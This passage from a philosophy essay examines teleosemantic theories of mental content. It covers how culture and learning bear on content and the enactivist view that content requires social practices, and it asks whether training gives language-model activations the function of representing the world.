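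The content claim is more plausible for skills. Suppose sailors teach their apprentices to steer by the swell, and keep teaching this because it gets boats to land. An experienced sailor has an inner state that varies with the angle between the boat and the swell. Shea allows selection on culturally transmitted traits to give behaviour a function, but his theory also requires an inner state whose relation to the world helps explain the behaviour's success. The sailor's state meets this requirement, so on his theory it represents the angle. For Dretske, it does so only if the apprentice's training gave the state control of the steering because it indicates the angle. Neander's theory would require that the training favoured a perceptual response to the swell itself, and that this counts as selection for that response.

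None of this has to benefit genes. If the sailors now used the technique only to win races, and taught it for that reason, the state could still represent the angle. So the negative half of the content claim, that a state can be about something without benefiting genes, is well supported. The positive half needs correcting, because what explains the copying can give a variant a function, but each theory needs something more to get from that function to a content. The hitchhiking ideal may not even have such a function.

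### Genes, memes and intentions

Millikan goes further and argues that genes, memes and people can have conflicting purposes. Her example is someone who tries not to blink. The purpose of the blink reflex is to keep things out of the eye, and the person's intention has the opposite purpose, at least for the moment. As Trakakis explains in a review of Millikan's *Varieties of Meaning*, she treats the two purposes as equally real, because all purposes "have their origin in adaptation by some form of selection".

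She says the same about memes. In another review of the book, Raiskums (2005) describes her view that a meme survives because it helps people coordinate, and that its purpose can conflict with those of genes and with a person's own. For example, a couple might grow up with the ideal of having two children but decide to have one so that they can afford a house. They really intend to stop at one, but their sexual desire still has the biological function of leading to offspring, and the ideal may still have the cultural function of producing two-child families.

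Millikan's *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes* discusses the fear that theories about genes and memes will replace ordinary explanations in terms of beliefs and intentions. The fear seems exaggerated if purposes can conflict as they do in the couple's case. We need the couple's intention to explain why they have only one child, since neither their genes nor the ideal they grew up with would lead us to expect that.

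However, biology still matters on this view when we assess the couple's desires. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan also counts acquiring harmful desires as a failure of the cognitive systems. If a desire for one child lowers the couple's fitness, then by this standard something may have gone wrong with how they acquired it, perhaps because their surroundings differ so much from those of their ancestors. It is still a desire for one child, so its content doesn't depend on whether it promotes fitness, but the mechanism that produced it still has a biological function.

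### Does Darwinian selection drop out?

Individual learning can separate content from fitness without culture. On Shea's account, when a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates its brain, that learning is enough to give the lever-pressing a function.

With culture, a variant can last even if it doesn't reward the person who has it. The rat keeps pressing because pressing rewards it, but an ideal that makes its holders miserable could survive if they passed it on to enough others before giving it up. Culture can therefore preserve states that neither natural selection nor the holder's own trial and error would have kept.

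Defenders of the independence claim still have to explain where the capacity for culture came from. Buskes (2013), in *Darwinism Extended*, argues that our ability to learn language has so many well-adjusted parts that only cumulative natural selection could have produced it. Genes may also influence which ideas spread. Dual-inheritance theory treats genes and culture as two systems of inheritance and, according to *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, holds that what people pass on depends largely on their hard-wired preferences. Nettle adds that when a custom does help people survive, the cause may be evolved minds reshaping what they learn rather than culture.

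This is good evidence that culture depends *causally* on Darwinian selection, but the independence claim is about what gives a state its content. People need oxygen to think about protons, yet oxygen isn't part of what makes a thought be about protons rather than electrons. Whether Darwinian selection is only a background condition, like oxygen, depends on the theory of functions.

On Millikan's theory, culture and experience may determine which new desire a person forms, much as the surface a chameleon sits on determines its pattern, but the desire gets its derived function from mechanisms that natural selection produced. So if Millikan is right, the independence claim is false.

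Shea allows learning to produce functions directly, as do Garson and Papineau. Suppose lightning creates a whole village of Swampmen, who try out ways of fishing and teach each other the ones that work. Shea could say that after a few years their techniques have functions, because feedback and teaching have stabilised them. Millikan's definition would even give the villagers' words direct functions, since it doesn't mention genes. But she would presumably deny that the villagers have beliefs for their words to produce, because nothing in their brains has the evolved function of producing beliefs.

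The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers a different way to defend the independence claim. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that culture produced some of the mechanisms we use to learn from others, including imitation and the ability to think about other people's minds. To copy a raised eyebrow, for example, a child has to connect the sight of someone else's face with the feeling of moving her own, which she can't see. Heyes thinks children learn such connections from mirrors and adults who imitate them.

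Some evidence about how people understand minds fits her view. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned an early form of a new sign language, with few signs for mental states. These adults often failed to predict what someone with a false belief would do, but did better two years later, after they had learned more of these signs. This suggests that people learn to understand false beliefs partly from their language. It doesn't rule out an evolved ability that needs language to develop, and many psychologists still think there is one.

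If Heyes is right, even Millikan may have to trace the functions of many copied items to mechanisms that culture produced. But on a theory of derived functions, those functions would still trace back to something that natural selection produced, because Heyes accepts that children inherit powerful general abilities to learn and an interest in faces and voices. She also doesn't claim that wanting and believing as such are cultural inventions.

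The spread claim therefore stands, and so does part of the content claim, namely that no benefit to genes is needed. The independence claim holds only if learning or copying can produce functions directly and those functions are enough for content. In that case, the claim also holds for the rat, which had no culture.

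## Does Darwinian selection yield content by itself, or are shared social practices needed?

The philosophers Daniel Hutto, Erik Myin and Glenda Satne would deny that the rat's brain states have any content. They think that neither natural selection nor an animal's own learning can make a state true or false, and that nothing had content until people began taking part in certain social practices. If they are right, culture created content rather than merely freeing it from biological fitness.

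### Targets without content

Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), accept much of Millikan's account of the frog. They agree that the history of snapping makes flies the target of the frog's response, and that snapping succeeds because the frog's inner state corresponds in a certain way to its surroundings. They call this basic directedness *Ur-intentionality*. But they deny that the inner state has content, so on their view it isn't true or false depending on whether there is a fly.

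When someone's immune system attacks harmless pollen, something has gone wrong, but we needn't say that any of her cells has made a false judgement about the pollen. Hutto and Myin think of the frog's snap at a pellet in a similar way.

We can set out their argument as follows:

1. A state has content only if a standard of truth or accuracy applies to it.
2. A history of Darwinian selection explains what an organism's responses target, and gives us a standard by which they succeed or fail.
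3. A response can succeed or fail by this standard without being true or false.
4. So a history of Darwinian selection is not enough for content.
5. Only social practices of the right kind, such as making claims and correcting them, bring in a standard of truth.
6. So content arises only with such practices.

Hutto and Myin support the third premise by arguing that we can fully explain how an animal interacts with the world without mentioning content. They support the fifth by pointing out that language users hold themselves to standards beyond themselves. For example, a child who calls a fox a cat may accept a correction, and so treat the correct use of the word as depending on something other than her own inclination to use it.

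Hutto and Myin also think their view removes the need to choose between "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" as the content of R. But a similar problem seems to remain, because they still have to say what target the history of selection sets, and the answer affects whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has missed its target.

### How could anyone join in?

A toddler learning the word "cat" from her father has to notice which animal he is looking at, realise that he is naming it, and want to use the word as he does. These seem to be perceptions, beliefs and desires with content. If content comes only from social practices, it is hard to see how she could have the states she needs to join one.

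Hutto and Myin trace the difficulty to three propositions:

1. Taking part in social practices requires cognition.
2. Cognition requires intentionality.
3. Intentionality requires content.

If all three propositions are true, a social explanation of content is circular, because people would need content before they could take part in the practices that are supposed to produce it. Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The Natural Origins of Content*, reject the third. On their view, the toddler could begin by following her father's gaze, copying his sounds and changing what she does when he frowns. These responses would be targeted but have no content, and she would acquire thoughts with content as she mastered the practice.

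Whether anyone needs this way out depends on whether selection really does leave out truth. Two other arguments suggest that it does.

### Fitness and accuracy

Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that being accurate can't be a biological function. Graham quotes his claim of a "root mismatch" between error and biological failure in *The Function of Perception*. Functions have to do with contributing to fitness, whereas accuracy is a relation between a representation and the world. An accurate representation does nothing for an animal unless the animal acts on it. According to Burge, selection favoured perceptual systems because their effects were good enough for fitness, not because they were accurate.

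Burge imagines an animal, something like a rabbit, that often runs from predators that aren't there. Each false alarm gives it exercise, which makes it better at escaping from real predators. The animal has misrepresented its surroundings, but he sees no biological function that has failed.

As Vicente explains in *Burge on representation and biological function*, Burge thinks perceptual representation requires *constancies*, such as the ability to keep seeing something as blue when the light changes. Animals can have these without social practices, and Burge doesn't conclude that content requires culture. So his argument supports Hutto and Myin's claim about what selection can't do, but not their claim about what culture adds.

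Graham replies that Burge sets too strict a condition on functions. Accuracy doesn't contribute to fitness in itself, but neither does pumping a fluid. A polar bear's white fur has the function of matching the snow, although this is useful only because it helps the bear approach prey unseen. Likewise, accuracy can be a function if it helps explain how perception keeps animals alive.

The rabbit-like animal's alarm may also have two functions: giving the animal exercise and detecting danger. A false alarm can fail to perform the second function even if it performs the first. An animal whose alarm put the predator in the wrong place might run straight towards the predator, and being fit would not help.

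Vicente uses Dretske's theory to explain how one process of selection could give a state two functions. If a state that indicates danger causes flight, and selection preserves that link, the state acquires the function of indicating danger and the function of causing flight. It can perform either one without the other.

The constancies that Burge emphasises may themselves have been useful. De Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, gives the example of a tiger stalking a deer. As the distance and light change, the tiger has to track the deer's size and position, and it would rarely catch anything if it usually got these wrong.

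These replies show that Burge has not ruled out accuracy as a biological function. But they assume that perceptual states can be accurate. Hutto and Myin could agree that a correspondence between the tiger's brain and the deer explains the tiger's success, and still deny that this correspondence is accuracy.

### Do functions borrow human standards?

Cash (2008), in *The Normativity Problem*, argues that teleosemanticists bring in human standards without noticing. To allow for misrepresentation, they need functions specific enough to distinguish correct from incorrect states. Cash thinks they get such functions only by relying on human practices, especially our practice of giving people's beliefs and desires as reasons for what they do. On his view, evolution can explain how creatures with these practices came to exist, but the practices themselves make thoughts correct or incorrect.

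Price's defence of Millikan's view of the kimu seems open to this charge because it depends on what would be a good reason to climb a hill, whereas Neander's argument about the frog doesn't rely on good reasons for snapping.

Error also doesn't always require a single precise content. If the history of selection left it open whether R means "fly" or "food", a frog that snapped at a plastic pellet would be wrong either way. Cash's argument is stronger if "small, dark, moving thing" is also a candidate, since R would then be correct on that reading. Even then, we would still need an argument that only human practices could settle what R means, because the kinds and causal relations that Artiga and Neander appeal to existed before people did.

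### Has teleosemantics already met the standard?

In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) reply that Hutto and Myin combine two requirements on content. One is that a state with content can be true or false. The other is that it represents its object in a particular way, or under a particular description. Mann and Pain argue that Millikan's theory meets the first requirement and doesn't need to meet the second.

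A common objection to teleosemantics is that adding a function to a correlation doesn't produce a standard of truth. The number of rings in a tree correlates with its age, but the rings are neither true nor false. Mann and Pain agree that a correlation isn't enough and accept that the objection may apply to Dretske's and Neander's theories. But Millikan starts from rules that selection has fixed, like the one that pairs bee dances with places, rather than from correlations. A dance is true if there is nectar at the place the rule pairs with it, and false if there isn't.

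Under this rule, a dance is also true if a confused bee happens to dance at the right angle, even though the mechanism that produced the dance went wrong. So truth is not the same as the proper working of the producer, and we can use the dance's truth to explain why the other bees found nectar.

Hutto and Myin accept most of this explanation, including the correspondence and the possibility of failure, but they don't call the correspondence truth. Mann and Pain worry that the disagreement would then be merely verbal. They think Hutto and Myin need the second requirement to avoid this.

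Mann and Pain explain that requirement with the example of Fred, who reads that Mark Twain has died and is hardly affected. Fred later hears from the grocer that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and he is upset. He doesn't know that Twain and Clemens are the same man. Since both beliefs are about the same man's death, many philosophers conclude that their contents must include different ways of thinking about him.

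Millikan instead explains the difference by saying that Fred has two separate concepts of one man. One is connected to the name "Twain" and to what Fred knows about the novels, and the other to the neighbour he meets in the street. The grocer's news upsets Fred because it activates the second concept. The two beliefs have the same content, but they are different states with different effects.

This is a good reply to the claim that content *must* include a way of thinking about something. It doesn't answer a different objection from the philosopher John Haugeland. He imagines birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds also avoid butterflies with a certain pattern of red and green stripes, although these are generally safe to eat. Haugeland argues that biology gives us no grounds for saying that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow,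 because normal birds of the species respond this way.

According to Haugeland, genuine representation requires a commitment to treating objects as having stable features that one can check in different ways. Mann and Pain reply that this commitment might depend on functions, including those from learning or culture. Millikan could also answer the example more directly. If avoiding butterflies helped these birds only when the butterflies were poisonous, the birds' state presumably means "poisonous", not "yellow". All the birds are then wrong about the striped butterflies, despite functioning normally.

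### Which came first?

Sterelny, in *Content, Control and Display* (2015), gives a different account of the origins of human thought. He suggests that our ancestors first came to use representations to control their behaviour in more complex ways, with support from resources outside their heads. As they came to depend more on cooperation, selection favoured individuals who could detect and respond to what was guiding other people's behaviour. Public signs of belief and intention then helped people coordinate.

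These signs later began to change the people who used them. Suppose a hunter tells her companions that she will wait at the river. They can plan around her intention, and she has a reason to wait because they are relying on her. Sterelny calls this influence "mindshaping", as opposed to merely reading minds.

On this account, the toddler can have thoughts with content before her first conversation, so there is no circularity. However, Sterelny assumes that the earlier control systems worked by representation, which Hutto and Myin deny. His account shows only that content could have come before practices of interpretation.

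Hutto and Myin have a harder task, because they must explain how creatures without content came to have it. Critics object that if their argument works against biological theories of content, it works equally well against social ones. Hutto and Myin reply that they can draw on more sciences, including anthropology and developmental psychology. But they still need to explain why correction by other people should produce a standard of truth if correction by experience doesn't. The standard can't just be agreement with the group, because a whole village can be wrong about whether a mushroom is poisonous.

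Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, agrees with radical enactivists that basic minds lack content, but argues that they assume a transition from directedness to content without explaining it in detail. He proposes to explain it with ecological psychology, which explains perception by the opportunities for action that an animal finds in its surroundings, together with a "non-descriptive" account of social norms.

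### Three divisions of labour

The dispute leaves three views of what Darwinian selection and culture each contribute:

| What Darwinian selection supplies | What culture adds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All content, directly or through evolved mechanisms that produce new states | Influence over which thoughts people have | Explaining what a new concept such as democracy is about |
| Basic content, as in perception | New kinds of content | Explaining how the two kinds fit together |
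| Only directedness towards things | All content | Explaining how truth and falsity arise |

Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being Clear on Content*, gives a reason to prefer the second view to the third. Cognitive scientists use a notion of representational content that doesn't require beliefs or desires, and Hutto and Satne's account doesn't allow for it. *Behaviourism Redux* raises a stronger objection, that directedness without content is a return to behaviourism, which has already failed to explain what animals do.

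Some of the best evidence for content in animals comes from scrub jays, which hide food and return for it. Nicola Clayton and her colleagues let jays hide crickets in one side of a tray and peanuts in the other. Jays prefer crickets, but the crickets had rotted after four days. By the third trial, most birds searched for crickets first after one day, but all of them searched for peanuts first after four days. The tray presumably looked much the same in both cases, so the birds must have been using something they retained about what they had hidden, where and how long ago.

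This makes it hard to explain the jays' behaviour as a fixed response to something in front of them. Hutto and Myin don't have to explain it that way, because they accept that animals can learn and even use inner stand-ins for absent things. They deny only that these stand-ins are true or false.

A similar disagreement arose over songbirds when the neuroscientist Eric Thomson commented on a summary of Hutto and Myin's book. A young bird may hear an adult's song months before it begins to sing. Its first attempts are poor, but they gradually come to match what it heard, unless it has since gone deaf. Thomson argued that the bird must compare its own singing with a stored representation of the adult's song. Myin replied that the adult's song had changed the young bird's brain in a way that later guided its learning, and that calling this change a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

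But the match between the stored pattern and the adult's song does seem to explain something. If the pattern were wrong, the bird would learn the wrong song even if everything else worked. Likewise, if a jay's inner state corresponded to the wrong side of the tray, the bird would look for the crickets there. Once we explain failures this way, we seem to have little reason not to call the states inaccurate. The evidence therefore favours the first two views over the third, although someone could accept it and still not use the word "content".

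Infants provide some further evidence. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that rotated backwards towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the hidden box should have been. This suggests that they expected the box to still be there, long before they could make or correct a claim. But this evidence is less clear than the evidence from jays, because psychologists disagree about what longer looking means, and infants grow up among people who talk to them.

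Other developmental evidence, such as the study of deaf adults in Nicaragua, suggests that culture adds a great deal. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks early humans first learned to share goals with particular partners and only later developed standards for a whole group. According to *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*, this sequence could help explain how people joined social practices before they had fully objective thoughts. Neither the study nor Tomasello's proposal implies that people's thoughts had no content beforehand.

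The choice between the first two views depends more on how we explain sophisticated concepts than on what jays and infants can do. Hlobil's *Teleo-Inferentialism* combines elements of both. On his theory, a concept gets its content from the norms for using it in inferences, and those norms depend on the proper working of our innate capacities. This is a more promising account of a concept like democracy than one that simply says a child's brain has the function of tracking whatever she has just encountered. How other people use the word, and which conclusions they accept or reject, can help determine what her new concept is about.

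## What does training give a language model's internal states the function of representing?

A child learning the word "democracy" relies on how other people use it, but she has also encountered cats, milk and rain directly, whereas a language model trained only on text has had no direct contact with any of them. When the model completes a sentence about rain, its internal states are *activations*, patterns of numbers that pass through its network and determine which words it produces. On a teleosemantic theory, some of these activations could be about rain if training gave them the function of carrying information about rain.

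The main worry is that a language model may have no way of connecting words with the things they refer to. Iwan Williams introduces it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and starts answering one of the speakers itself. Its replies may be sensible, but it has no way of connecting the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Many current models process images as well as text, but the text-only case is the hardest for anyone who thinks training can supply content.

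### How training changes a network

In pre-training, developers give a network part of a text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The training program then compares this with the token that actually came next. If the network gave that token a probability of p, its *loss* on this example is

L = −ln p

A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7. *Gradient descent* then changes each of the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, in the direction that would reduce the loss:

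new w = old w − η ∂L/∂w

The derivative measures how fast the loss rises as the weight w increases, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for an enormous number of examples.

Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights. Developers may first train the model to reproduce good answers to a set of instructions. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, reviewers then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer. The program uses these predictions as rewards and adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

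### Is gradient descent selection?

Natural selection worked on populations of frogs, some of which left more descendants than others, whereas gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single network. We can apply the two tests from the dispute about learning, copying with lineages and differential retention, to decide whether gradient descent can give functions directly.

Each version of the network is arguably a descendant of the one before. The two versions share nearly all their properties, the earlier one helps to cause the later one, and different earlier weights would have led to different later weights. But the copying test also requires rivals that leave fewer copies. Here each version has exactly one successor, however well or badly it performs, so the network as a whole fails the test. (Developers may train several networks and keep the best, but this explains little about the detailed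 workings of the one they keep.)

There is a mathematical link between the two processes, though. Suppose we train a network by mutation instead. At each step we add a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and keep the mutant only if its loss is no higher than its parent's. About half of the mutants disappear. Among the rest, changes that make no difference to the loss cancel out on average, which leaves an average step of

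−(σ/√(2π)) ∇L/|∇L|

∇L is the vector of all the derivatives ∂L/∂w, and |∇L| is its length. On average, then, the network moves in the same direction as it would under gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin, Park and colleagues (2021) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that training by small mutations and selection is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added.

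This shows that the two processes can produce the same result, but not that they are the same process. A baker could find the best oven temperature by baking pairs of loaves at slightly different temperatures and keeping the better setting each time, or by working out from each loaf which way to turn the dial. Only the first method involves rival settings. The selected-effects theory is about what actually happened, and in gradient descent the inferior variants of the network never existed. Still, it would be strange if a network's states could be about something only when its engineers had used the more wasteful method of testing rivals. Someone who finds this strange could relax the tests or doubt that the details of a history matter so much.

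Rival mechanisms may exist inside a single network. Early in training, a model might have two rough mechanisms that make "Warsaw" more likely after "The capital of Poland is". One favours any city that texts often mention alongside Poland, while the other combines something specific to Poland with something common to all capitals. The pressure to raise the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If one mechanism already makes p high, little pressure remains to strengthen the other, and later training may overwrite it. The two would then be competing for something like a common resource, as Garson's latest condition requires, and the winner would persist because of its effect on the prediction.

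But gradient descent also builds mechanisms from scratch, through many small changes that each lower the loss a little, and this need not involve rivals. So some of a model's mechanisms probably pass the retention test, while others are more like Garson's cases of neural construction. Shea's theory avoids the problem because it counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, with or without rivals. One could also appeal to derived functions. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski traces a chain in which evolution optimised people, people optimised gradient descent, and gradient descent optimised the model. However, a function that comes from engineers' intentions depends on states that already have content.

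### Two conditions for reaching the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, treat training as a form of selection and argue that it can connect even a text-only model to the world. On their view, an internal state represents something outside language if it meets two conditions:

1. it carries information about that thing, because causes connect the two; and
2. selection or learning favoured the state for carrying this information, so that carrying it is now the state's function.

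Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easier to meet. There are texts about fires partly because people have seen fires, so the texts carry information about what fires are like. Even the order of words can be informative, because people tend to describe events in the order in which they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". A language model's connection to fires is indirect, but people are also connected only indirectly to many things they think about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it from others. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, a language model is one more link in such a chain.

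Williams is more doubtful, because people constantly use words when the things they refer to are absent, past or fictional. This makes the word "coconut" a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. But a large body of text can still carry information about what coconuts are like or where they grow, and that seems to be enough for the first condition.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate function is to predict tokens, and its success depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can also have *ultimate* functions, which it performs by predicting tokens. Their main argument is based on fine-tuning. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Fine-tuning then strengthens whatever activations led to accurate answers. Since accuracy depends on how things are, not just on which words usually go together, these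 activations acquire the function of carrying information about the world. The model may still produce falsehoods, because a state can have a function that it fails to perform.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure. Pre-training makes language models impressive, Grindrod argues, so it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's impressiveness doesn't determine whether its states have content. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any. This reply seems right, because if content requires a standard of accuracy, fine-tuning could make the difference by introducing one, even if it improved the answers only slightly.

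They argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network with limited capacity can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves, and its activations encoded whether each square was empty or held a disc belonging to the current player or the opponent. When researchers edited the activations to switch a disc from one player to the other, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

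This is good evidence that the network uses an encoding of the position, but less clearly evidence that the encoding is about something outside the text. The rules of Othello determine the position from the list of moves, so one could say the network represents a complicated fact about the list. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that pre-training probably supplies such functions only in limited domains, because most text doesn't follow strict rules.

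Their boldest suggestion is that a model can acquire a function from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Suppose a prompt pairs several colour words with the numbers that produce those colours on a screen, and the model then has to give the numbers for "cyan". Whether the answer is right depends on the colour. They think the examples may lead the network to favour activations that suit this task. But anything that persists here because of its past effects seems to do so only for as long as the prompt lasts, so this is a weaker case of selection than either kind of training.

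Suppose that one model is pre-trained and then fine-tuned, while a second is only pre-trained but, by coincidence, ends up with the same weights. Both models would respond to every prompt in the same way, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second lacks whatever content the first got from fine-tuning. Anyone who thinks that Swampman has beliefs will probably find this hard to accept.

### Warsaw or Kraków?

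Williams illustrates the difference between the two stages of training with an example. Suppose a model answers "Warsaw" when someone asks for the capital of Poland. The capital then officially moves to Kraków, but nobody retrains the model. For a short time, the news hardly spreads and most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. Williams asks whether the model's answer is now an error.

Williams follows Shea in taking a disposition's history to determine what counts as success. Pre-training changed the model's weights according to which token came next. If the most likely continuation of a sentence was false, training made the model more likely to produce it, and the process did not detect that it was false. Training often reinforced true answers too, but only because people often write true things. In the terms used for the polar bear's coat, there was selection *of* true answers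 but selection *for* likely ones. A model with only this history has the task of producing likely continuations. Since "Warsaw" is still the most likely continuation, the answer is not an error.

In fine-tuning, reviewers may judge answers by how helpful, honest and harmless they are. If reviewers reject an answer because it is false, its falsity helps explain why the model becomes less likely to repeat it. A model trained this way can have the task of giving true answers, and by that standard "Warsaw" is an error.

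These verdicts concern the model's answer and don't settle what its activations represent. A purely pre-trained model might represent the real capital as a step towards predicting text. For instance, to continue a story about someone who is bad at geography, it could first identify the real capital and then choose a different city. Or it might rely directly on which city names tend to occur with which country names. Both models would produce likely text, but only the first would have a state about Poland's capital.

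### Which match with the world matters?

Researchers have found many ways in which activations correspond to the world. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave language models colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". The activations for these words resembled one another roughly as the colours do, though the match was modest. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's activations.

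Williams warns that such a match could be a coincidence, or a side effect of a match with something else. If people write about similar colours in similar ways, activations that match how people use colour words will also match the colours. He therefore applies two tests, taken largely from Shea.

The test of *causal sensitivity* is whether the relations among the activations make any difference to what the network does. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match the layout of her town. The shades still don't represent the town, because nothing in her brain responds to them.

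Some relations among activations seem to pass this test. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick gave language models the example of France and Paris and then asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the network added a list of numbers, or *vector*, to its activations, which turned a state that would have produced "Poland" into one that produced "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to a state for China, the output moved towards "Beijing", and for Somalia it moved towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism. But when it worked, a single relation between activations seemed to stand for the relation between a country and its capital.

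The test of *relevance to success* is meant to identify what a model's activations have to match for the model to do well. Word statistics don't always match the real capitals. For example, people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, and separately adjusting them to match the word statistics more closely. If the first change improves performance more, this suggests that the model's success depends on the match with the real capitals. Researchers have to measure performance by how well the model predicts text if it is purely pre-trained, and by how often its answers are true if it has had suitable fine-tuning.

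Chen and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment in 2023 by moving models' activations for city names towards or away from the values that corresponded to the cities' real coordinates. Moving the activations away made the models much worse at naming each city's country, while moving them closer helped only a little. Williams points out that the experiment judged purely pre-trained models by whether their answers were true, not by how likely the answers were, and didn't test whether the activations matched word statistics instead. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models use these activations, but weaker evidence that the activations are about places.

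Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident. They argue that, according to the leading theories of representation, there is strong evidence that activations refer to things in the world and can be true or false. For theories that require a state to carry information, they cite *probes*, simple programs that predict facts about the world from a network's activations. They also apply theories that require a representation's structure to mirror what it represents. They argue that research on models' internal "world models" shows that language models can also reason effectively about the world. They also respond to sceptics who ask how a model that receives only text, with no perception or feedback from action, could understand prompts about the outside world.

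The evidence fits several theories, which helps their case because the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. But there is stronger evidence that activations represent *something* than there is for any claim about *what* they represent. A probe could find a city's latitude in the activations even if the network were tracking how people write about northern cities. Accidental matches are also a problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* says that larger models provide more opportunities for them, and describes a 2026 study in which many reported similarities between different models' activations disappeared once the researchers controlled for this.

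### The facts, or what people believe?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges the claim that language models represent the world by appealing to the requirement of a selection history. It concludes that the activations of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs expressed in texts and reviewers' judgements. Reviewers can reward true answers only if they recognise them as true.

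We can see the difference by adding a second situation to the Kraków case, in which everyone has heard about the move but most of the world's text still names Warsaw. The three standards then give different verdicts on "Warsaw":

| What the answer has to match | Hardly anyone has heard about the move | Everyone has heard, but most text still says Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| The usual patterns of text | Correct | Correct |
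| What people believe | Correct | Error |
| The facts | Error | Error |

The argument for the second standard is that reviewers reward the answers they believe. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would reward "Sydney" and not "Canberra". The 2024 paper *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* draws the related conclusion that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide their data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. On Millikan's theory, the frog's state is about food because food explains why snapping helped. By the same reasoning, a fine-tuned model's states might be about what people believe, because those beliefs explain why its answers earned rewards.

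Defenders of Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that facts often explain reviewers' beliefs. If a reviewer looks in an atlas and then prefers "Canberra", the fact that Canberra is the capital helps cause the reward. Reviewers also make different mistakes. One may be wrong about Australia's capital and another about Nigeria's, so a mechanism that tracked the real capitals could earn more approval overall than one that tracked any single reviewer's opinions.

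This reply works well for capitals, which are easy to check. It is weaker when most reviewers share a mistake or can't tell which answer is true, because fine-tuning then rewards the popular answer just as it would reward the true one. The same model might therefore have some states that represent geographical facts and others that represent only what people think. The conference paper argues that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world, so it doesn't treat its conclusion as a reason to dismiss language models.

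### Is the connection borrowed?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that gradient descent keeps some internal configurations and not others, but denies that this connects a model to the world. A frog's prey detector gets its function from selection on animals that went hungry if they snapped at shadows, so the world itself provides the standard of success. For a language model, success means producing suitable text. The reviewers who judge that text know about the world, but the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu therefore concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the reviewers.

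Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model to Mars, where gravity is 0.38 times as strong as on Earth and "outside" means a lethal vacuum. The settlers' use of words like "heavy" and "outside" changes as they get used to these conditions. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text from Mars. He thinks this shows that the model's states vary with text about a world, not with the world itself.

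But the Mars case has the same structure as the Kraków case, since the world has changed and the text doesn't yet reflect the change. It shows that the model can't update itself, but the model's states could still have content. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars. The map would be useless for navigation there, but it would still be a map of Earth.

Having someone else set the standard doesn't settle what a model's states represent either. A trainer can teach a guide dog to stop at kerbs by rewarding it whenever she judges that it has stopped in the right place. The dog learns to detect kerbs, not her opinions about them, even though she sets the standard. A text-only model differs importantly from the dog because it can't see kerbs and has only what people have written about them.

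Cojocariu has a better argument based on this difference. When a fly leaves, the frog's detector stops responding, because the fly was controlling it. Fires helped to cause the texts that shaped a model's weights, but no fire has ever controlled the model's activations in this way. He treats this kind of control as essential to the cases that made teleosemantics plausible.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's uranium example is a problem for a general requirement of this kind, because people can think about many things that have never affected their senses. Cojocariu can answer that people build such thoughts on their encounters with other things, and that a text-only model has no encounters to build on. The difference is real, but a defender of teleosemantics could deny that it matters. If content requires only information and a suitable history, the information can come through other people.

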